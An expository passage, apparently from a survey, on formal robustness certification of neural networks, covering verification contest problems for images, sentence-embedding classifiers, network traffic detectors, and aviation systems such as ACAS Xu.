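Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green makes a network read a red traffic light as green. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 does not cover this change, even though it affects only one pixel.

It is better to certify robustness to the particular change that matters than to enlarge the ball. Above an ℓ∞ radius of 27/255, the balls around some CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap, so a classifier would have to give the same input two different labels to be correct throughout both balls.

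One set of contest problems tests robustness to camera movement. Its proposers used a detailed 3D model of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. A verifier has to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image in which each pixel lies between its lowest and highest calculated values. These images include all those produced by the movement, but also many that no camera could produce, which makes the proof harder. The permitted movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

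Another set contains versions of a handwritten digit with different amounts of slant, produced by a generative network. The verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce for the chosen range of slant, so it gives little assurance about real handwriting if the generator is inaccurate.

### Text and network traffic

Text has no natural perturbation ball, because the number of changed letters or words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing a word with a synonym may leave the meaning unchanged, while adding "not" can reverse it.

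The safeNLP contest problems use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent sentences. The developers took questions put to chatbots, such as requests for medical advice, and created variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. For each question, they drew the smallest box in a 30-dimensional space that contains the embeddings of all its variants. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same answer. The proof does not cover a paraphrase whose embedding falls outside the box, and the box may contain many points that correspond to no sentence. The proof also covers only the classifier, not the language model that produces the embeddings.

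For network traffic, an attacker's abilities can define the perturbation set. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* adds noise only to the 14 to 27 features, depending on the dataset, that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. On one dataset, the detector abstained on 8% of inputs, compared with 68% when the noise affected all features.

On two of the three datasets, the method certified 55% to 100% of samples at an ℓ2 radius large enough to cover a shift of 0.05 in every feature an attacker can set. The experiments used recorded traffic rather than a working security system, and the certificates do not cover features that attackers can influence only indirectly, such as the average flow rate.

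### What has been certified in aviation?

Cullen and colleagues say certification research is still far from ready for practical use. Le and Cao note that neural networks already operate in cars and approved medical devices. This does not mean that anyone has certified the networks' robustness. The best-known work in aviation concerns prototypes and test cases.

The ACAS Xu networks are prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs a turning instruction. Researchers defined ten safety properties for 45 networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

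Most of the 139 proofs that α,β-CROWN found for these networks in the 2026 contest cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of small balls around test examples. Such a proof has no sampling error, because it applies to every state in the range. Covering a whole range is feasible with five inputs but not with the thousands of values in an image. The proofs concern single instructions, so they do not show that two aircraft following a series of instructions will stay apart.

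Other contest problems require proofs about how a system moves, across nine control tasks with two to six state variables. They combine the controller, the equations of motion and the safety limits into one network. The verifier must prove that every state the network labels safe, within a bounded region, respects the limits and leads to another safe state at the next step.

The contest also uses a network that estimates the remaining working life of aircraft equipment from sensor data. One property to prove is that small errors in the readings change the estimate by no more than a set limit. The European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods to check neural networks for aviation.
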